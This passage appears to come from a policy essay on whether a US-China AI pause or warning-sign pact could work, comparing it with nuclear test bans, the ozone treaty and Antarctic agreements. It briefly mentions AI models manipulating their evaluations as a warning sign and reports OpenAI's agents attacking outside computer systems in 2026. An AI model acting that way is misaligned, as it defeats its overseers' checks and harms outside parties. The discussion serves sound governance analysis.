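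In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University, argues that even the most plausible kind of pause would fail. This would be a limited slowdown that begins when the strongest models cross agreed thresholds. Governments associate AI with survival and military advantage, and each would have to slow down while suspecting that its rival had not. Nuclear arms control relied on rare materials and visible plants, whereas AI relies on data, algorithms, chips and skilled people spread across the world economy, and in Amir's view "knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented".

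Amir's main evidence is that American chip controls did not stop China. Within a year of the United States tightening them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. This is good evidence that one government cannot hold another back by denying it technology, but weaker evidence about a pause that both sides had agreed to, since China had every reason to get around the controls.

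The spread of knowledge is a more serious problem, because better methods would gradually make controls on chips less effective, and a long pause would increasingly have to rely on limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 kinds of mechanism governments could use to check such limits, but takes no position on which research to forbid. The list is a useful reply to the claim that research is impossible to monitor, though it does not show that the mechanisms would catch a small team that had a good idea and its government's protection.

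Commercial pressure to end a pause would come from inside each country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that voluntary measures will not be enough because the economic and political incentives to defect are so strong. A binding rule weakens a company's incentive to defect, because its competitors have to stop too and it can keep selling its existing models. Its investors would still lose the growth they had invested for, and they would lobby for a restart at every review. They would have far more money and better access to ministers than the whaling industry ever had.

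States outside the agreement may be harder to deal with. France and China tested in the open air for years after 1963 and the test ban survived, but the superpowers were well ahead and could keep improving their bombs by testing underground. Members of an AI pause would have to stop advancing while outsiders continued. The pause would therefore last only if members could keep outsiders short of chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, or persuade them to join before they came close to catching up.

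Distrust underlies all of these objections, and it would remain without a pause. A leading state could try to reassure its rivals by promising never to use its AI to overpower them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why the promise would be hard to believe. Dangerous abilities may emerge on their own as models become more capable, and developers do not know how to make a model reliably refuse certain requests, particularly from its own operator. The tools for verifying such a promise are also new. A rival could more easily check that a large training run had not happened than check what a finished model would never do.

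### Pacts built on warning signs

Some proposals try to do without trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two governments agree on when to brake AI development instead of how fast it should go. Wagman, who chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, thinks Washington and Beijing will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military uses. They do share an interest in not losing control of AI.

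Under Wagman's proposal, both sides would agree on early warning signs in advance. These could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying more skilfully to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual jump in chip use. When a sign showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, both sides would slow or stop specified kinds of work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

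Unlike an immediate halt, this plan requires neither government to give up anything until a sign appears. A limit is also easier to accept before anyone knows who will reach it first, as the Antarctic states found in 1991. But the most useful signs come from inside a company's research, where a rival cannot see them. The United States and China still disagree about whether a tremor in June 2020 was a nuclear test, even though an international network recorded it. A claim that AI does 60 percent of a laboratory's research would be much easier to dispute.

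If one side slows when a sign appears, the other also has to slow, and if one side restarts, the other has to be willing to do the same. The halt to nuclear testing survived when the United States chose not to answer India's 1998 tests with its own, but a country that ignored a restart in AI could lose its lead for good.

Gan's result about empty threats is a problem for an AI pause, because the governments most afraid of a race are the least likely to restart one as a punishment, and a rival that knew this could cheat at less risk. These governments would need a penalty that hurts the violator without making AI more dangerous for everyone, such as cutting off its chips or trade. Sanctions work slowly, though, and would do little against a state that expected a decisive lead within months.

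Amir proposes giving up on a pause and focusing on rules each state would want to follow whatever its rivals do. For example, a military has its own reasons to keep a human in charge of lethal force and to keep a line open to its enemies in a crisis. The agreement between Trump and Xi in November to keep humans involved in military decisions supports Amir's view that these rules are much easier to accept. Such rules would not help much if the danger came from building the models rather than from using them in war.

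### Whether agreement takes a disaster

Many people in AI policy expect governments to act only after a serious accident. History partly supports this. Fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat nine years before the 1963 test ban, and the Cuban missile crisis came only ten months before it. The whaling vote followed the collapse of one species after another. In Antarctica, an Argentine ship ran aground and leaked fuel in January 1989, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in Alaska that March. On 22 May, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the prime minister announced that Australia would not sign the convention allowing mining. States then negotiated the mining ban in just under a year.

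The other cases did not need a disaster. Twelve states agreed to freeze territorial claims in Antarctica in 1959 because a research programme had gone well, and geneticists paused their experiments in 1974 because they feared a danger that never materialised. The comprehensive test ban followed the end of the Cold War.

A disaster does not guarantee an agreement. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed American regulation but produced no treaty, since the damage stayed inside one country. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments adopted two conventions within five months. Fallout had crossed Europe, everyone knew which reactor it came from, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to write the texts. The conventions were also easy for governments to accept, because they required them to report accidents and offer help, not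 to close reactors. After the Fukushima reactors failed in 2011, the agency produced only a non-binding action plan.

Preparation mattered at least as much in protecting the ozone layer. Governments had signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Binding limits followed in 1987. It helped that the largest producer of the harmful chemicals was developing substitutes.

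After OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026, companies paused some training and the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but neither government limited development. A larger accident might prompt stronger action, although its cause could be much harder to establish than Chernobyl's. Investigators would have to work out whether to blame the model, the company, a careless customer or a thief who had stolen the weights. Governments could also decide that they needed more powerful AI to defend themselves. Washington and Beijing argued over the origin of Covid, and the United States is not part of the pandemic treaty that members of the World Health Organization adopted in 2025.

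Nuclear negotiators also had the advantage that everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Supporters of an AI pause want governments to act on a forecast, because an accident serious enough to convince everybody might come from a system that nobody could stop. Waiting for proof is therefore a poor plan, but governments are unlikely to sign a full halt without it. Drafting an agreement, training inspectors and agreeing on a list of warning signs would demand much less of them, and they would need all three within weeks of a serious but survivable accident.
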